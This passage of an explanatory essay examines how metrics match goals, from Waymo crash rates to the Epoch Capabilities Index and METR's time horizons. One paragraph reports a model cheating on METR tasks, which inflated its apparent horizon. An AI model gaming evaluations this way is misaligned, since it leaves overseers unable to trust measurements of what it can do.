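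| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,030 | 190 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The most important row has the fewest crashes. With only three, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with the 58 expected crashes, that is still a very large reduction, between 85% and 99% if the human figure is exact.

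Smaller samples can provide almost no information. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's figures for Atlanta, where Waymo had no serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance (e^−1.2) of having no serious crashes over that distance.

Deaths are rarer still, at roughly one for every 85 million miles driven in the US. A fleet would have to drive about 255 million miles without a death to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that it is safer than the average driver. Measuring how much safer would take far more miles. The company also keeps changing its software and adding new streets, so results from the early miles may not apply to its current cars and routes.

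Crash rates miss other failures too. A car that stops in the road and blocks an ambulance may do serious harm without touching anything. Serious questions about individual crashes can also remain even when the rate is low. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports that a Waymo car struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica. The company said the car had braked from about 17 to 6 miles an hour, and the child reported minor injuries. Federal investigators opened a case.

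Waymo's figures are strong evidence that its cars are safer than the average human driver in the places where they operate. The figures provide little evidence about safety in snow or on country roads, where human crash rates would also differ.

### What the good matches have in common

| Metric | Goal that its best value nearly matches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate on Switchboard | Transcribing calls between strangers | Meetings, unfamiliar voices, which mistakes matter |
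| CASP score for single chains | Knowing a protein's shape | Complexes, motion, strength of drug binding |
| Hurricane track error | Knowing where a storm will go | Strength, consistency, the cost of rare misses |
| Acceptance by a proof checker | Knowing that a formal statement is true | Whether it is the intended statement, and why it is true |
| Crash rate | Driving safely on the roads served | Other places, harm without a crash, precise death rates |

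Metrics match the goal better when they measure the desired result directly. People care about a storm's position and about crashes in themselves, while an intervention is only a hint that something might have gone wrong. Comparison with a reference can also work well if there is essentially one right answer. Resemblance to an experimental structure is therefore a good score for most single proteins, but matching one translator's wording is a poor score for a translation.

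The source of the test cases also matters. CASP entrants predict unpublished structures, and hurricane forecasters predict storms that haven't happened yet, so neither can practise on the answers. Switchboard, by contrast, was a fixed set of calls, and most of the training recordings were of the same kind. Proof checking doesn't need this protection, because a correct proof is still correct if it was memorised.

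Averages cause trouble when some mistakes are much worse than others. Counting serious crashes separately from minor ones partly solves this problem. Word error rate doesn't address it at all, and track error does so only if forecasters look at the dangerous storms one by one.

In most of these cases, the top of the metric stopped matching the goal when people replaced a narrow goal with a broader one. AlphaFold 2 performed as well as its score indicated, and so did Microsoft's system on ordinary telephone calls. People were disappointed because they expected AlphaFold 2 to design drugs or Microsoft's system to follow any conversation.

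Five cases can suggest these features but can't establish a rule. Even if they were a random sample, a rule that held in all five could still fail in as many as 45% of other cases, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%. They are instead well-known cases with well-known outcomes, and it is easy to choose the goal afterwards so that the metric seems to fit or miss it. The features also tend to occur together, so we can't tell from these cases which matters most. A fair test would start with metrics whose outcomes nobody knew yet. Researchers would write down each goal, predict from these features how well the metric's ceiling would match it, and wait for systems to reach that ceiling.

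## Does a scale with no top score avoid the problem?

All five of those metrics have a best possible value. Forecasters who want to follow AI over many years increasingly use scales with no top score, because a single benchmark is useful for too short a time. The best models of 2026 score close to 100% on many tests that were moderately hard for GPT-4 in 2023, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on tests that still distinguish between the models of 2026. Forecasters also can't simply join the charts for two tests, since 60% on one may take far more ability than 60% on the other.

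Two popular scales have no maximum score. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability.

### How overlapping tests become one scale

Both scales use *item response theory*, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. The methods estimate the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the test items at the same time. In the simplest version, the *Rasch model*, a model of ability *a* succeeds on a test of difficulty *d* with probability

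*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

This is the Elo formula in different units, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. The log-odds of success equal *a* − *d*, so a model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 95% when it is three units higher. A benchmark therefore separates models well only within about three units of its own difficulty.

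Suppose that two models take two tests, with these invented scores (log-odds in brackets):

| | Basic test | Advanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% (0) | 12% (−2) |
| Newer model | 88% (+2) | 50% (0) |

Only differences between ability and difficulty matter, so we can set the basic test's difficulty to 0. The older model scores 50% on it, so its ability is also 0. The newer model's log-odds on the basic test are 2, so its ability is 2. The older model's log-odds on the advanced test are −2, so that test's difficulty is 2. We can check these values against the fourth score. The newer model's ability equals the advanced test's difficulty, so it should score 50% on that test, and it does.

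Nobody runs a third model on the basic test, which is too easy for it, but it scores 88% on the advanced test, so its ability is 4. It scores 27% on a new expert test (log-odds of −1), so that test's difficulty is 5. The third model is four units above the oldest one. The two have no test in common, but the advanced test connects them. The scale can keep rising as long as each new test shares some models with an earlier one.

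Real scores don't fit this neatly. If the newer model had scored 73% on the advanced test, its log-odds would have been 1 instead of 0, and no set of abilities and difficulties would match all four scores. The closest fit in log-odds misses each score by a quarter of a unit. The model may have a particular talent for whatever the advanced test measures, but a scale with one number per model can't represent that.

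### The index in 2026

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI appears to have set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, since its table lists those two models without an error range. If we gave 130 points to the older model described above and 150 to the newer one, the third model would get 170.

In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 were both within a point of it, so we can't tell from the index which of the three was best. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. At the faster rate, Fable 5's interval covers more than five months of progress.

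Epoch AI fits each trend only to models that held the record when they came out, 13 with reasoning and 10 without. It extends the line for reasoning models to 170 points on January 1, 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for the next record holder. That range allows for errors in the scores and scatter around the line, but not for a change in the line's slope.

### How METR measures a time horizon

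An index score of 162 means nothing to someone who hasn't studied the index. METR's scale has a familiar unit. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. Then it runs each AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times, and fits a curve to the results:

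ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the task's length in human time and *p* is the agent's chance of success. Each doubling of *t* lowers the log-odds of success by *β*. The 50% horizon is the length at which the log-odds are 0, which is 2^(*α*/*β*). The 80% horizon is the length at which they are ln 4, or about 1.39. The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(1.39/*β*) times the 80% horizon, and this ratio depends only on how steep the curve is.

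The table compares two invented agents. Agent A has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a *β* of 0.6. Agent B has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a *β* of 1.5.

| Human time | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 65% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 18% |
| 40 hours | 23% | 1% |

Agent A has a longer 50% horizon than Agent B, at 10 hours, but its 80% horizon is 2 hours, compared with B's 2.6 hours.

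Real gaps between the two readings are also large. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Extending that curve to 99% would give about half a minute, but that estimate is unreliable. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far less than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

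Kwa also warned that the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon. Only two numbers describe each agent's whole curve, so improving on very long tasks flattens the curve, which can lower the agent's 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a version of the curve with the same *β* for every agent usually predicted results on unseen tasks better. In that version, the two horizons always rank agents in the same order.

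A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Letting it try again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

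### From minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the scale, using 170 tasks. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and at that rate agents would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) in about 2030.

Progress has been faster since then. METR published its latest update in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about 10-fold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months. A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would reach 167 hours in the summer of 2027 at the faster rate.

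### Where the tasks run out

The formula has no maximum, but the tasks have a maximum length. If an agent attempts 100 equally difficult tasks and passes 51 instead of 50, its estimated ability rises by 0.04 units. If it passes 99 instead of 98, the estimate rises by 0.70 units, nearly 18 times as much, though the extra success may have been luck. If it passes all 100, the best estimate is infinite, as with a chess program that wins every game. The opposite happens at the bottom of the scale. StableLM, a small language model from 2023, has an ECI of 54, with an interval from 33 to 72.

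METR ran into this problem during 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks then in use took people 16 hours or longer, and that METR marked every horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Kwa put the usual error at a factor of two in either direction, but Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, called the benchmark "nearly saturated". The scale had no top score but had still saturated in practice, which showed up as wider intervals rather than scores near 100%.

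When few tasks remain, scoring decisions can also change the result considerably. Metavert reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but this worked for only weeks when METR tried it in January 2026. METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the best agents soon became too capable for these tasks to measure. The November update added much longer ones. In a METR report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that measuring those skills was becoming more difficult.

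Long tasks are expensive to build and to time. METR had no valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, and Kwa says that most of the longer tasks were estimated this way. If experts consistently overestimate how long such tasks take, part of the recent acceleration could come from that error. A forum discussion, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, raises the possibility that the time horizon will stop being worth maintaining in its original form, and that many of its replacements won't use human hours.

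Adding new benchmarks to the ECI takes less work because nobody has to measure how long people take to complete them. Somebody still has to write tests that the best models fail.

### What both scales leave out

An index, like the average of the ten insurers' tests, can't make up for cases that every benchmark leaves out. Adding harder tests of the same kind lets the index measure higher performance but doesn't widen the range of cases it covers.

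METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Many jobs that take a person months involve working with other people, and Kwa notes that METR had no tasks in which the agent goes back and forth with a human. It is therefore unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone, because the tasks can't distinguish the two.

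The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what someone who has known the code for years can do in a day.

Horizons vary widely by subject. METR applied the same method to other subjects and found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen. In Kwa's most extreme example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On some kinds of work, the length of a task hardly affects whether a model succeeds. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, didn't correlate with a model's success on it.

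### What one unit is worth

Equal steps on either scale need not be equal steps in ability, let alone towards a goal. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. An agent could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with only a small improvement, but would need a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's chart shows these as equal steps because both are tenfold increases.

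They also compared METR's published horizons with their own model's ability estimates, which don't depend on converting difficulty into time. After rescaling, the two series were almost identical, so the chart may be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. The curve could bend again in either direction beyond the longest tasks, and a straight-line fit wouldn't reveal it.

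The ECI isn't based on human time, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes a point harder to interpret. It is also unclear what such a number measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* warns that when researchers extract a single factor from many benchmark results, the factor can mostly reflect the model's size. That finding comes from older downloadable models, and reasoning models have since made large gains that size alone doesn't explain. But it shows that a single number can fit the scores well without measuring general ability.

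Neither unit shows what score is high enough for a particular use. A company that wants to automate its bookkeeping can't look up the ECI at which a model would be ready. It can't work this out from a time horizon either, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

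### The case for open-ended scales

The best argument for these scales is that their trends are much more reliable than their individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same number does not affect the doubling time. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and the doubling time wrong.

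Agreement between different measures also counts in favour of scales with no top score. METR now has its own capability index, the MCI, and Techkoll reports that the MCI has stayed on its earlier trend, as the ECI has.

METR correctly predicted that horizons would keep growing exponentially, and they did not stall at tasks of an hour or two, but its original rate was too slow. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, compared with the factor of 2.4 implied by a doubling every seven months. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, reached the edge of that top fifth more than a month before the end of the year. The new tasks make the comparison inexact, but the forecasts were clearly too low.

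Kwa still defends the time horizon as an intuitive way to compare AI with people, and its unit lets outsiders argue about what it means, though many of them misread it. The hours in a ten-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone, and agents usually finish much faster. A ten-hour horizon also doesn't mean that someone can safely hand over any task shorter than ten hours.

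### Results outside the tests

If either scale tracks useful ability, higher-scoring models should do better at real work, and by a predictable amount. The available evidence that they do better is stronger than the evidence that the amount is predictable.

OpenAI and Google have published data on the tasks that AI completes inside their companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with time horizons projected from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A projected horizon of ten hours would correspond to about 18 minutes of real work at OpenAI and 15 at Google.

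Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated trend between June and October 2026, which suggests that a forecaster could not correct for the gap by dividing every horizon by 33. The exact ratios are very uncertain, because four months is a short period and the comparison depends on an uncertain conversion from ECI to hours. The direction agrees with METR's study of software maintainers, whose decisions gave a much shorter horizon than automatic tests did.

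In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the organisation behind the ECI. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and the results were similar. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These tasks are closer to what forecasters of automated research care about than a programming exercise with a known answer, but a model's failure on them doesn't lower a time horizon fitted to other tasks.

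AI is nevertheless having large effects on real work. Newsroom America also describes a METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Kwa says that to connect such a figure to a time horizon, researchers would have to record, for tasks of many lengths, how long people spend instructing an agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. With those records for several generations of models, they could test whether doubling the horizon saves a predictable amount of human time.
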